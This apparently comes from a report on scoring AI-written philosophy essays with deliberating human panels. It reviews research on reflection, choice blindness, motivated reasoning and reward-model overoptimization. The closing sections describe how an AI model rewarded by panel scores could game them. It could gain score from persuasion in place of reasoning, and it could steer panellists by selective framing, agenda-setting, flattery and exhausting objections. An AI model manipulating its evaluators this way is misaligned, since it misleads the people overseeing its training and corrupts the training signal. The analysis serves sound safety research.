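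In the online experiment with the Linda puzzle, 166 of the 215 people gave the same wrong answer for the same reason, and only 19 solved it. Two participants chosen at random would have agreed on the wrong answer about 60% of the time and on the right one less than 1% of the time. Social pressure didn't cause this agreement, because the participants had never met. The puzzle misleads most people in the same way, and a philosophical argument could too.

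An organizer can make shared errors less likely by giving panels different experts and separately written briefings, and by recruiting from places with different politics. If a Boulder panel and a Colorado Springs panel gave an essay the same score, that would be better evidence for the score than agreement between two Boulder panels. The organizer could also include essays with deliberate logical mistakes and count the mistakes that no panel catches, though this works only for mistakes the organizer can recognize.

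These precautions vary the people and what they hear, but every panel still reads the same essay. If the phrase "received a life" leads one panel to treat the pig's existence as a gift, it will probably have the same effect on the next.

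## Does individual reflection correct philosophical judgments?

A panellist misled by the phrase "received a life" might still notice the problem herself if she thinks about the essay for longer. The experiments so far give little support to philosophers' common assumption that their own judgments improve in a similar way. People given a little more time and nothing new to think about mostly keep their first judgment of a philosophical case.

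### The reflection defence

Philosophers often test a theory against an imagined case. In one, Wanda looks at a station clock that shows three o'clock. It is three, but the clock stopped days ago and is right only by luck. Wanda has a good reason for her true belief, yet most philosophers think she doesn't know the time, so knowledge must require more than a true belief held for a good reason. Surveys of ordinary people have since found that judgments about such cases can depend on culture, wording and the order in which people read them, none of which should matter.

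Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021), in *On Second Thought*, call one reply to these surveys the reflection defence. Its supporters hold that philosophy relies only on careful judgments, so faults in the quick judgments that the surveys record don't count against it. The case for replacing two-minute ratings with deliberated verdicts similarly assumes that careful thought can avoid the faults of quick judgments.

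If the defence is right, people who think harder should give different answers, closer to those of philosophers. Kneer and colleagues tested this in five experiments with just over 1,800 paid online participants, using four cases on which philosophers largely agree.

| Case | Philosophers' usual view | What many other people say |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda reads the right time off a stopped clock | She doesn't know the time | She knows it |
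| Kate has studied for an exam, goes blank, and hesitantly writes the correct year of Queen Elizabeth's death | Anyone who knows something also believes it | She knew the year but didn't believe it |
| A film executive adopts a profitable policy without caring that it will make the films better, or in another version worse | What he knew doesn't depend on whether the result is good | He is more likely to have known if the films got worse |
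| John has heard only that "Gödel" proved a theorem, which Gödel actually stole from Schmidt | By "Gödel", John means the thief | He means the man who proved the theorem |

The experimenters tried four ways of making people reflect. One group had to wait 40 or 60 seconds before answering and was told to read slowly and imagine variations on the case. A second group expected double pay for the right answer, and a third expected to have to explain their answer in detail. A fourth first solved a mathematical puzzle, a standard way of prompting analytic thought. A control group simply read the case and answered.

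In four of the five experiments, none of this made a significant difference. In the fifth, a rerun of the clock case with 264 people, those who expected extra money were more likely to say that Wanda knows the time, which moved them further from the philosophers. People who answered slowly without being told to gave much the same answers as people who answered fast, and people who reported enjoying analytic thinking answered much like those who did not.

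The film case bears most directly on whether careful judgments escape irrelevant influences. Participants were much more likely to say the executive had knowledge when the films got worse, and this gap remained when experimenters made them wait, offered them money, asked for explanations or gave them puzzles. Professional philosophers don't seem immune either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported in 2015 that the order and wording of moral dilemmas still affected philosophers' answers when they were asked to reflect first.

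These interventions were mild, though. Double pay meant an extra 20 to 50 cents, and waiting a minute is much closer to making a snap judgment than to thinking for a weekend. Kneer and colleagues also acknowledge that they could have missed small effects. The results show that people's answers moved little, but they can't establish how good those answers were, because agreeing with philosophers doesn't guarantee being right.

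The philosopher Antti Kauppinen has a more demanding idea of reflection. He thinks we can find out someone's considered judgment only through dialogue, by varying the example, drawing out implications and offering other interpretations. Kneer and colleagues reply that philosophers don't usually do this before they judge a case, so philosophical method can't depend on it. That is a reasonable reply in a dispute about how philosophers work, but an AI developer doesn't have to use the same method. Kauppinen's dialogue is close to what a good panel would do, and these experiments didn't test it.

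### Mistakes by one's own lights

Extra thought helps with many other tasks, and Kneer and colleagues suggest an explanation. People change an answer on reflection if it was a mistake by their own standards. If they are confident in the answer and see nothing wrong with it, they use the extra time to find reasons for it.

This would also explain why a second look brought Emery Cooper's LMCA ratings so much closer to the group's. People rating critiques make many mistakes that they would admit if they noticed them, such as misreading a premise or guessing how many claims are true. A participant who thinks Wanda knows the time hasn't made that kind of mistake. Rereading the story will only confirm that the clock showed three and that it was three.

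The pig essay could contain either kind of error. On a second reading, a panellist may notice that its figure for pigs' lifespan contradicts an earlier paragraph. She is less likely to notice that "received a life" assumes someone was there to receive it, because the phrase seemed fine the first time.

### Can an argument change a moral view?

Kneer and colleagues gave people time or motivation but no arguments. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, tested the effects of both reflection and arguments. In their first experiment, participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose tempting answers are wrong. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, not 10. People who took the test before judging moral dilemmas gave more utilitarian answers than those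 who took it afterward.

In the second experiment, participants read about consensual sex between an adult brother and sister, which most people immediately condemn, along with a strong or weak argument that it was acceptable. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but only when they had extra time to think. This looked like good evidence that people can overcome a moral reaction by reasoning if someone gives them a good argument and a couple of minutes to consider it.

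The finding has not held up in replications. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), which takes its main title from the original paper, reports two replications with Czech students, one with 347 people and one with 717. Half had two minutes to consider the argument and half had none. In the first replication, neither the time nor the quality of the argument made a difference. In the second, the stronger argument had a very small effect, with or without the two minutes. FORRT's online atlas of replications has an entry, also titled *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, that lists two more attempts, both of which failed. In one, taking the reflection test first did not make people more utilitarian.

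Studies also disagree about the direction in which reflection shifts moral judgments. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes research in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral rules but not to consequences. A developer therefore can't assume that a more reflective panel will lean towards any particular moral theory.

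Longer exposure to an argument seems to change judgments more. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article, could watch a related video, and spent 50 minutes discussing the topic with a teaching assistant. Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. Among 495 students with campus restaurant receipts, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

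This is the best evidence here that philosophical argument can change minds on a question people care about, and the receipts make it hard to dismiss the result as students telling a teacher what they think the teacher wants to hear. But it isn't evidence that solitary reflection changes minds, because both groups attended a philosophy class and thought about ethics, and only the students who met arguments about meat changed their minds about it. Schwitzgebel and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reading, the video or the discussion made the difference. The reading also argued for vegetarianism, and the students moved in that direction. An equally skilful defence of eating pigs that had good lives might have moved them the other way, and the AI would be trying to do roughly that to a panel with its essay.

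### Defending a judgment one never made

Research on choice blindness, people's failure to notice that someone has switched their choice, suggests that developers may struggle to recognize a considered verdict by the reasons a panellist gives for it. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first choice blindness experiment, in which people picked the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice while holding the photograph. On three of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. Participants missed 87% of these switches at the time, and some praised features that only the rejected face had.

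Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did the same with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a Swedish park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some people rated general principles and others rated issues then in the news, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned the page, a slip of paper with the original statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, uncovering statements with the opposite meaning next to the same ratings. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should not monitor email now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should. The experimenter then asked participants to read aloud and explain three of their answers, two of which now had the opposite meaning.

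Participants noticed 34% of the reversed principles and 49% of the reversed issues on the spot, usually assuming that they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Overall, 69% accepted at least one reversal. People noticed more reversals when they had strong opinions, but they still missed nearly a third when their rating had been a 1 or a 9. Three raters who didn't know which answers were genuine unanimously judged that 53% of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once.

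Some participants may have forgotten which box they ticked and reasonably trusted the form. That would explain why they accepted the rating, but not why they so readily found arguments for it. Hall and colleagues suggest, more generously, that people can see merit on both sides of a hard question and are more flexible than their ratings imply.

### Swapped choices in AI feedback

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, moved the experiment to the task that reward models learn from. Fifty online workers each picked the better AI answer in 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the rejected answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the worker to justify the choice. The workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 didn't object to any.

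One worker had chosen an answer that explained why people associate Lucifer with Venus, the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet. The worker praised it for providing "specific and accurate information".

Although 91% of the swaps passed without objection, only about a fifth clearly led someone to defend a choice they hadn't made. Wu had language models sort the justifications by content, then checked the results by hand. In 69 cases the justification described the answer the worker had chosen, in 42 it described the swapped answer, and in 71 it was too vague to tell. Some of the other workers may have noticed something odd and carried on, since paid workers have little reason to complain about a web page. Wu also recorded each choice before swapping it, so the experiment can't show that the choices were careless.

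AI judges were no more dependable. Wu told 15 language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, but they could read their earlier reasoning. When the models first gave only their choice, without reasoning, four became significantly easier to fool, and DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Most models also changed their answers in response to simple disagreement. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but called the other answer much better, the typical model switched about 91% of the time.

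Wu then flipped some of the labels in a standard preference dataset to see how unreliable verdicts affect a reward model. With 10% of the labels flipped, the reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs fell by less than one percentage point, a drop that a developer would probably not notice. Flipping the 30% of pairs on which the two answers were closest in quality nearly destroyed the signal, whereas flipping the 30% with the clearest winner did much less harm. Comparisons between philosophical essays will often be close. With half the labels flipped, the labels carried no information, and the reward model mostly ranked answers by length.

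### Why a fluent justification proves little

People's reasons for a verdict are evidence that they considered it only if they struggle to give reasons for verdicts they haven't considered. Suppose panellists can fluently justify 90% of their considered verdicts and 80% of their unconsidered ones. The odds that a verdict was considered then rise by only an eighth when a panellist justifies it fluently.

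Those percentages are invented, but Hall and colleagues have data on a similar comparison. Their raters read transcripts of people's explanations and estimated the rating each person was defending. The estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual ratings for genuine opinions, and 0.71 with the reversed ratings for reversed opinions that people had accepted. People therefore explained the reversed opinions, which they had never expressed before, at least as clearly as their own. In Wu's experiment, justifications after unnoticed swaps also matched genuine ones in length and writing time.

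A developer who rewards panellists for articulate reasons might therefore select articulate people without getting more considered verdicts. The content of a justification is more useful than its fluency. A comment that an essay "argues its case well" could apply to any essay. But if a panellist names the objection that nobody loses anything by never existing, and explains why the essay's reply fails, others can check whether she is right. This doesn't show that the objection caused her verdict, but the rest of the panel can use her reasoning even if she thought of it afterwards.

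People are also better at checking other people's reasons than their own. Trouche and colleagues (2016) had participants solve reasoning problems and justify their answers, then showed them one of their own arguments as if it came from someone else. More than half of those who didn't recognize the argument as their own rejected it, and they rejected their bad arguments more often than their good ones. They had been able to see the flaws, but looked for them only when they thought the argument was someone else's. An organizer could use this without deceiving anyone by mixing all the panellists' written reasons together without names and having everyone criticize them.

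### When more time helps

Extra time helps a panellist most when she uses it to learn something new, such as a fact about how farmed pigs live, an objection, or a different reading of a sentence. Kneer and colleagues' participants got only extra time, whereas the students who studied the ethics of meat got arguments along with their 50 minutes, and the people who solved the puzzle about Linda and Patrick after first getting it wrong had read a short argument.

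Thinking alone can still help people whose own judgments conflict. According to Daily Nous's summary of *In Defense of Reflection* (2013), the philosopher Valerie Tiberius points out that much of the research behind doubts about reflection concerns people analysing their reasons. She defends another kind of reflection, in which people fit their values and needs into a coherent whole. A panellist who approves of the pig essay may later realize, on her own, that she would never accept the same excuse from a parent. This conflict gives her a reason to change one of the two judgments, though nobody has told her anything new. An organizer could prompt this by asking panellists to apply the essay's argument to a different case.

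How people are asked to reflect also matters. Kneer and colleagues cite a 1980 experiment by Koriat and colleagues in which people became less overconfident when they listed reasons for and against each answer before choosing. Asking a panellist to defend a score she has already given encourages her to repeat her first impression. Wu recommends having raters state their criteria before giving a verdict, which at least prevents them from choosing criteria to fit it.

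Some people could discuss an essay in panels while others simply score it twice on their own. The organizer could add a third group, who never meet but read a page of written objections between their two scores. If this group's scores moved about as far as the panels' did, and in the same direction, developers could skip most of the meetings and collect many more verdicts on the same budget.

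## Does greater reflective ability make people more ideologically biased?

An organizer who wants careful verdicts could recruit people who are good at reflecting, but those people may also be more politically divided. In *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, Kahan (2013) found that the Americans who did best on a test of reflection also disagreed most along political lines on a question connected with climate change. Later experiments have mostly failed to confirm that more able people are more biased, though the largest ones still suggest that people interpret evidence somewhat more accurately when it favors their own side.

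### Measuring reflection

The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of three puzzles, including the one about the bat and the ball. In another, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake after 48 days, and the question is how long it took to cover half. The answer is 47 days, because the patch doubles on the last day, but many people think of 24. The arithmetic is easy, so the test mainly measures whether people check the first answer that occurs to them. Even so, only 25% of the 1,750 American adults who took the test for Kahan solved the lily pad puzzle, and 13% solved the bat and ball.

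In motivated reasoning, what people want to be true or what their group believes shapes their conclusions. Many researchers regarded it as a kind of carelessness, in which people accept a welcome conclusion as readily as they accept 24 days, the intuitive but wrong answer to the lily-pad question. If so, people who check their first thoughts should be less prone to it.

Kahan, a law professor at Yale, expected greater reflective ability to make people more ideologically biased. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but she can lose friends or standing if the people around her disagree with it. It is therefore in her interest to agree with them, and if she reasons well, she will be better at finding grounds for doing so. Kahan thinks this happens without any conscious decision.

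### Judging a test by who does well on it

After participants took the reflection test, Kahan asked them to rate, on a six-point scale, whether the test was good evidence of how reflective and open-minded someone is. Some had just read that people who accept the evidence for climate change tend to score higher on the test. Others had read that people who reject that evidence tend to score higher, and a control group read neither claim.

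| What participants read | Average rating from the left | Average rating from the right |
|---|---|---|
| Neither claim | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| People who accept climate change score higher | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| People who reject climate change score higher | 2.6 | 3.1 |

People on the left and right both rated the test more highly when it flattered their side, and by about the same amount. Kahan then compared people who had solved two puzzles with people who had solved none. Among those who read that climate skeptics score higher, the partisan gap in the chance of calling the test valid was 28 percentage points wider for people who had solved two. Among those who read that believers score higher, it was only 8 points wider, which could easily have been chance. The data support his prediction only in the first condition.

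### The skin cream and the gun ban

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, then tried a task with a right answer. They gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers, and showed each of them the results of an invented study. In one version, the study was about a new skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
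|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Didn't use it | 107 | 21 |

The cream appears to have done harm, because about 75% of its users got better, compared with 84% of non-users. It can seem to work because far more users got better than got worse, and more users than non-users got better, but there were also more users overall. A second version switched the column headings, which reversed the right answer. Two other versions used the same numbers to show whether crime fell or rose in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns.

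Across all four versions, 59% of people gave the wrong answer. Of the most numerate tenth, 75% read the skin-cream table correctly, but only 57% did so for the gun table. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people who answered seven numeracy questions correctly with people who answered three. The next table shows how many percentage points more likely the higher scorers were to read the gun data correctly.

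| | Data favor their own side | Data favor the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 | 11 |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 | 3 |

Neither figure in the last column differs reliably from zero. Numeracy clearly helped people only when the right answer favored their side, so it widened the partisan gap. Less numerate people were 25 percentage points more likely to read the data correctly when it favored their side, and numerate people were 45 points more likely. The 20-point difference between the two groups has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true effect could be quite small.

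Kahan and colleagues call this pattern motivated numeracy and attribute it to people's tendency to stop thinking once they reach an answer they like. Suppose a liberal glances at the table and gets the impression that the gun ban reduced crime. She likes that answer, so she stops. If her first impression is that the ban increased crime, she looks again, and if she is good with numbers, she works out the percentages.

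If people read essays in the same way, a panel of able people who oppose eating pork would find the mistakes in the pig essay but miss similar ones in an essay they agreed with. A model trained on their scores would learn to argue carefully only for conclusions the panel dislikes. Choosing less able panellists wouldn't solve the problem, because even on these figures, the numerate people did no worse than the others at reading unwelcome data.

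### Repeating the experiment

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the result. For *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), Persson, Andersson and colleagues published their analysis plan in advance, then repeated the experiment with 3,000 people. They found no general tendency for numeracy to widen the political gap.

Kahan and Peters had argued that failed replications might be due to small or unrepresentative samples. So for *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023), Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand recruited 2,355 people from a panel representing the American population, after one of the original experimenters had agreed that it was representative enough. They reused the numbers from the original experiment and added four topics to gun control: health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

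People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the result suited their politics. Numeracy improved their reading by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the result suited them. On gun control, the original topic, politics made a clear difference among the less numerate half and hardly any among the more numerate half, which is the opposite of what we would expect if numeracy increased bias. However, each topic had fewer than 500 participants, and this contrast could be chance.

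Stagnaro and colleagues count one successful independent replication, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results, one of them by Persson and colleagues. These counts depend on how one defines the effect. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (2019), Connor, Sullivan and colleagues say they reproduced motivated numeracy among 746 Western Europeans reading about immigration, but they didn't find that the most numerate were more polarized. Stagnaro and colleagues count this as a failure, which is reasonable because added polarization is the part of the theory that would worry an organizer.

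Politics sometimes makes no difference to how well people read data. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, showed 1,114 people similar tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other topics, and Democrats and Republicans read them about equally well.

Two studies from 2024 also leave the question unresolved. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024) found that people's attitudes skewed their reading of climate data, but couldn't establish whether numeracy changed the size of this effect. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, gave the skin-cream and gun tables to 1,000 American online workers. They found motivated numeracy when they classified people by their prior beliefs about the topic, but not when they classified them by politics, which suggests a different explanation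 for the original result.

### Disagreement without a motive

In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand point out a flaw in the usual experiments. People with different politics also start with different beliefs about the facts, and those beliefs can make them judge evidence differently even if none of them wants a particular answer.

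Suppose Ann is 90% sure that the pigs on a certain farm live well, and Ben thinks the chance is 10%. An inspector visits and reports that the pigs don't. Ann and Ben know that the inspector is equally likely to be one who is always right or one who decides by tossing a coin.

A reliable inspector would give this report only if the pigs live badly, which Ann thinks has a 10% chance of being true. A coin-tosser would give it half the time. By Bayes' rule, Ann should now think that the chance the inspector is reliable is

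(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1/6

For Ben, the same calculation gives

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.64

Ann and Ben have both reasoned correctly from what they believed, yet Ann thinks the inspector is probably useless and Ben thinks he is probably reliable. If Ann eats pork and Ben is a vegetarian, an experimenter who asked only about the inspector would conclude that each was defending their own side.

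The report also lowers both people's confidence that the pigs live well, Ann's from 90% to 75% and Ben's from 10% to about 4%. Both sets of odds fall by a factor of three, because the report is three times as likely if the pigs live badly (75%) as if they live well (25%). People can therefore grade a piece of evidence very differently without becoming more polarized about the facts.

This example closely resembles Kahan's first experiment. Someone already confident that climate skeptics are less open-minded had reason to doubt a test on which skeptics did better. Reflective ability could strengthen the effect if more reflective people apply their existing beliefs more consistently. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand examine that possibility in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*.

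The gun table is harder to explain this way, because participants had to say what the data showed, and the percentages are the same whatever one believes about guns. But beliefs can still affect how long people look at the table. A shopper may add up her bill only when the total surprises her, which is a sensible way to save effort even though it misses mistakes in bills that seem about right. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a 2024 philosophy paper, questions whether the mechanism Kahan describes involves motivation at all.

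Some of the data fit this explanation. Yu and Opfer found that numeracy gave people a greater advantage when the table agreed with their earlier beliefs, even when it was about skin cream, a topic unlikely to affect their friendships. However, Yu and Opfer hadn't planned this analysis, and their participants' overall accuracy was close to chance. Kahan and colleagues had noticed something similar in their own results. A person with average politics and average numeracy was 26 points more likely to read the gun table correctly when it showed that a ban increased crime, perhaps because many people on both sides expected a ban to fail.

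When Stagnaro and colleagues took people's earlier beliefs into account, people were still about 8 points more likely to be right when the result suited their politics. Some of that gap may still come from earlier beliefs, because a short questionnaire can't capture all the relevant ones. It's most likely that politics does bias how people read evidence, but only modestly, and that greater ability doesn't generally make the bias worse.

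### Giving people more time to think

Gordon Pennycook and David Rand proposed a rival account in their 2019 paper on fake news, *Lazy, not biased*. People who did well on the reflection test were better at telling false headlines from true ones, even when the false headlines suited their politics. Philosophy Talk's *Does Thinking Help Stop Fake News?* counts this as support for optimists about reasoning. But people who do well on the test may also know more about the news, so the result doesn't show that thinking itself made them better at spotting false headlines.

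*Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020) tested whether reflection increases political bias by having people judge the same headlines twice, first under time pressure while doing a memory task, and then without a time limit or a second task. They believed false headlines less the second time, while their belief in true ones didn't fall. The gap in belief between headlines that favored their own side and those that didn't stayed the same. If reflection mainly served to defend one's own side, that gap should have grown.

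That is encouraging for panels, but false headlines often contain something implausible that a second look can reveal. Philosophical essays are more like the arguments for and against human-caused climate change that the same three researchers had people assess in *Reasoning about climate change* (2023). They asked participants about their beliefs beforehand and made some of them judge the arguments under time pressure and a memory load. Thinking more brought people's ratings closer into line with their earlier beliefs. After accounting for those beliefs, the researchers found that thinking more didn't increase the effect of party.

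Two days of deliberation are therefore unlikely to make panellists more partisan, but they may make each panellist's score more closely reflect her view of the conclusion. If most of the panel shares that view, the model will be rewarded for conclusions that match it.

Survey evidence is also disputed. In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, Kahan says that the people who score highest on measures of reasoning are the most polarized about climate change and gun control. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook found little partisan disagreement on many of the controversial scientific issues they studied. Better reasoners generally held more pro-science beliefs, and there was very little sign of motivated reasoning. Both findings can be true if only a few issues become markers of political identity, and Kahan says that few do. Eating meat may be such a marker for some panellists but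 not others.

### Should an organizer select for ability?

The experiments give an organizer little reason to avoid able panellists. In the largest samples, ability helped people read both welcome and unwelcome data. Even if Kahan and colleagues were right, a panel of able people from both sides would still be better than a panel of less able people from both sides, because each side's members would at least find the mistakes in the essays they disliked.

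It is less clear that the Cognitive Reflection Test would pick the right people. Its puzzles have answers that anyone can verify, while the hardest part of judging the pig essay is deciding how much an objection counts. Kahan found that men, white people, and people with more education or income tended to score higher, and religious people lower. Political outlook made almost no difference, so a panel of high scorers could be politically mixed but have too few religious members, which might matter a good deal on a question about how people should treat animals. Only about a fifth of his sample solved two or more puzzles, so filling twelve places would require testing about 60 people. Many regular online workers have also seen such puzzles before.

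A sample of the work would make a better entrance test. Candidates could rate a few critiques with clear flaws, such as the one that misread the premise about Aunt Dahlia's belief. This would test the skill the panel needs, and the organizer could choose flaws that don't depend on anyone's politics or religion.

### Should a panel mix ideologies?

Like-minded groups tend to become more extreme when they talk, which is one reason to include people with different views on a panel. The table experiments add another, because a panel drawn mostly from one side can favor that side even if its members never talk.

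Suppose each panellist is 9.3 points more likely to judge evidence correctly when it suits their side, as in the experiment by Stagnaro and colleagues, and the bias is equally strong on both sides. With ten panellists from one side and two from the other, average accuracy would be about 6 points higher for evidence the majority likes than for evidence it dislikes. With six from each side, the difference would disappear. Individual panellists would be no more accurate, but their combined mistakes would no longer favor one conclusion, so a reward model would learn less bias from them.

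A person's party is often a poor guide to which side of a panel they should sit on. In Yu and Opfer's sample, political outlook correlated only 0.24 with beliefs about gun control and crime. For the pig essay, the organizer should ask candidates what they think of its conclusion and use their answers to balance the panel.

A balanced panel may not be representative. If 90% of the public thinks that eating pork is acceptable, a panel split six to six gives the other 10% five times their proportional share of the seats. This makes sense on the evidential reading, where the extra critics are there to find mistakes, but it is harder to defend on the constitutive reading, where it gives a minority's standards much more influence over what counts as right. That is another reason to leave questions about values to a representative panel.

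### Asking about the argument

Ann and Ben disagreed about the farm before and after the report, and they also disagreed about the inspector. They would still have agreed on how far the report should move somebody's odds, since the factor of three doesn't depend on what either believed about the pigs. An organizer who wants scores that don't depend on a panellist's starting point should ask questions like this. A panellist's answer to "Is this a good essay?" can reflect her opinion of the conclusion. It would be better to ask her how far the objection should move someone who hasn't made up their mind.

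Cooper and colleagues' rating scales come close to this, but Kahan's participants still divided along political lines when he asked them only about the quality of a test, not about climate change. Ann and Ben also agreed in advance on how likely the inspector was to be reliable. Two panellists may not agree in advance on how reliable a philosophical intuition is, and if they don't, they will answer even the better question differently.

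How the organizer presents the material may matter as much as who reads it. When Yu and Opfer replaced the table of numbers with two shaded lines that showed the proportions, correct answers rose from 43% to 56%, and the rise was about the same whether the numbers concerned guns or skin cream. The political skew didn't shrink, but people of all views made fewer mistakes. For an essay, the nearest equivalent might be a numbered list of its premises beside the text, though someone would have to write the list fairly.

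The organizer can also measure how much a panel leans by switching an essay's conclusion, much as the column headings were switched in the table experiments. One essay might argue that most people who have thought hard about eating pork consider it acceptable, so it is acceptable. A second essay would replace "acceptable" with "wrong" throughout, leaving the flaw in the reasoning the same. Each panellist would read only one essay, chosen at random. If people who eat pork marked the second essay lower and vegetarians marked the first one lower, the scores would depend on the conclusion. The organizer could then compare panellists who did well on the entrance test with those who did badly to see whether the more able ones lean further. An effect as small as the one in the table experiments would take hundreds of readers to detect, but each reader would need only a few minutes.

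## Why would an AI learn to steer the deliberation that scores it?

An organizer can balance the opinions on a panel before it meets, but the panellists then read text from a model that is rewarded for whatever raises the score. Good reasoning raises it, and so does steering the panellists, which needn't be intentional. The training algorithm receives only the score, which doesn't show whether reasoning or steering produced it.

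### Picking the best of a hundred

Suppose a model writes 100 essays on eating pigs, and the developer keeps the one that a panel scores highest. Treat each score as a sum:

S = Q + P

Q is the quality of an essay's reasoning, and P is the persuasive effect of everything else in the text, such as the word "received". An average essay scores 0 on both. Assume that Q and P each follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and are independent, so well-reasoned essays are no more likely than others to contain persuasive wording. Q has a variance of 1, so an essay with a Q of 1 is one standard deviation better than average.

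The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of a high score to credit to quality. With averages of zero, it becomes

expected Q = S × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(P))

If P also has a variance of 1, the winning essay scores about 3.55 on average, with half from quality and half from persuasion. Deliberation could make P vary less between essays by exposing persuasive wording, or vary more by giving that wording more time to sway people.

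| Effect of deliberation on persuasion | Variance of P | Winner's score | Winner's expected Q | Winner's expected P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposes much of it | 0.25 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| Leaves it unchanged | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Gives it longer to work | 4 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

The essays in this example differ in persuasiveness by accident, and the developer only wants a good one. The winner is still more persuasive than average in every row, and reinforcement learning would make essays like it more common. The scores are also misleading, because the highest winning score comes with the worst reasoning.

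Deliberation therefore helps only if it reduces persuasion's effect on the score relative to quality's. If two days of discussion double both effects, the winner's expected quality stays at 1.77.

### Very high scores

Under these assumptions, harder selection produces better essays on average. With equal variances, the best of 10,000 essays would have an expected Q of 2.72, up from 1.77 for the best of 100. Half of the expected gain in score would come from persuasiveness instead of better reasoning.

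Gao and colleagues got a worse result when they tested Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A large reward model stood in for human raters, and smaller reward models were trained on its labels. When they optimized a language model's answers against one of the smaller models, the large model's scores for those answers rose at first and then fell. Independent, normally distributed errors can't cause such a fall. Gao and colleagues think it happened mainly because the answers became unlike anything in the smaller model's training data, which made its predictions unreliable.

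Gao and colleagues could see when to stop because they had the large model's scores. A developer who trains a model on philosophy has no such scores and could easily go past the peak. Regularly retraining the reward model on new verdicts should make the decline after the peak less severe, but by Gao and colleagues' calculation it wouldn't reduce the effort that goes into selecting for errors of the P kind. A new panel that also favors "received" would put the same error back into the data.

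Gao and colleagues also found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance, which is discouraging when each deliberated verdict costs so much. That threshold is probably lower now, since the much newer LMCA judge improved with only a few hundred. Newer models may also be more dangerous to optimize. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

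It also matters whether P has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than a bell curve allows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if P is independent of Q and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of essays above a given score eventually falls back to the average as the required score rises. An enormous score then almost always comes from an enormous P, so it is no evidence of good reasoning. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect with normally distributed errors, but shows that with heavier tails, pushing the score higher can reduce quality.

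Quality (Q) and persuasion (P) may not be independent either. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops that assumption and shows that the outcome depends on how the two vary together. Suppose panels like bold simplifications, which usually make the reasoning worse. If P has a variance of 4 and a correlation of −0.6 with Q, the best-scoring essay of 100 has an expected quality of −0.31, so the developer would do better to pick one at random. Nobody has measured these quantities for philosophical essays, and the case for deliberation depends heavily on them.

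### Acting while the panel deliberates

So far, the AI has finished its essay before the panel meets. An AI that also answers panellists' questions, or chooses what they should discuss next, can influence them repeatedly and adapt to their responses. Without improving its reasoning, it could raise its score by:

- choosing the information, for instance by describing the pigs' outdoor life and leaving out the slaughterhouse
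- framing the issue, as when it speaks of the life a pig "received"
- ordering the material so that the hardest objection comes up when nobody has time to pursue it
- setting the agenda, perhaps with a long morning on whether pigs feel pain, which the essay handles well
- flattering a wavering panellist about her fairness whenever she says something favorable
- exhausting the panel by answering every objection at such length that people stop raising them

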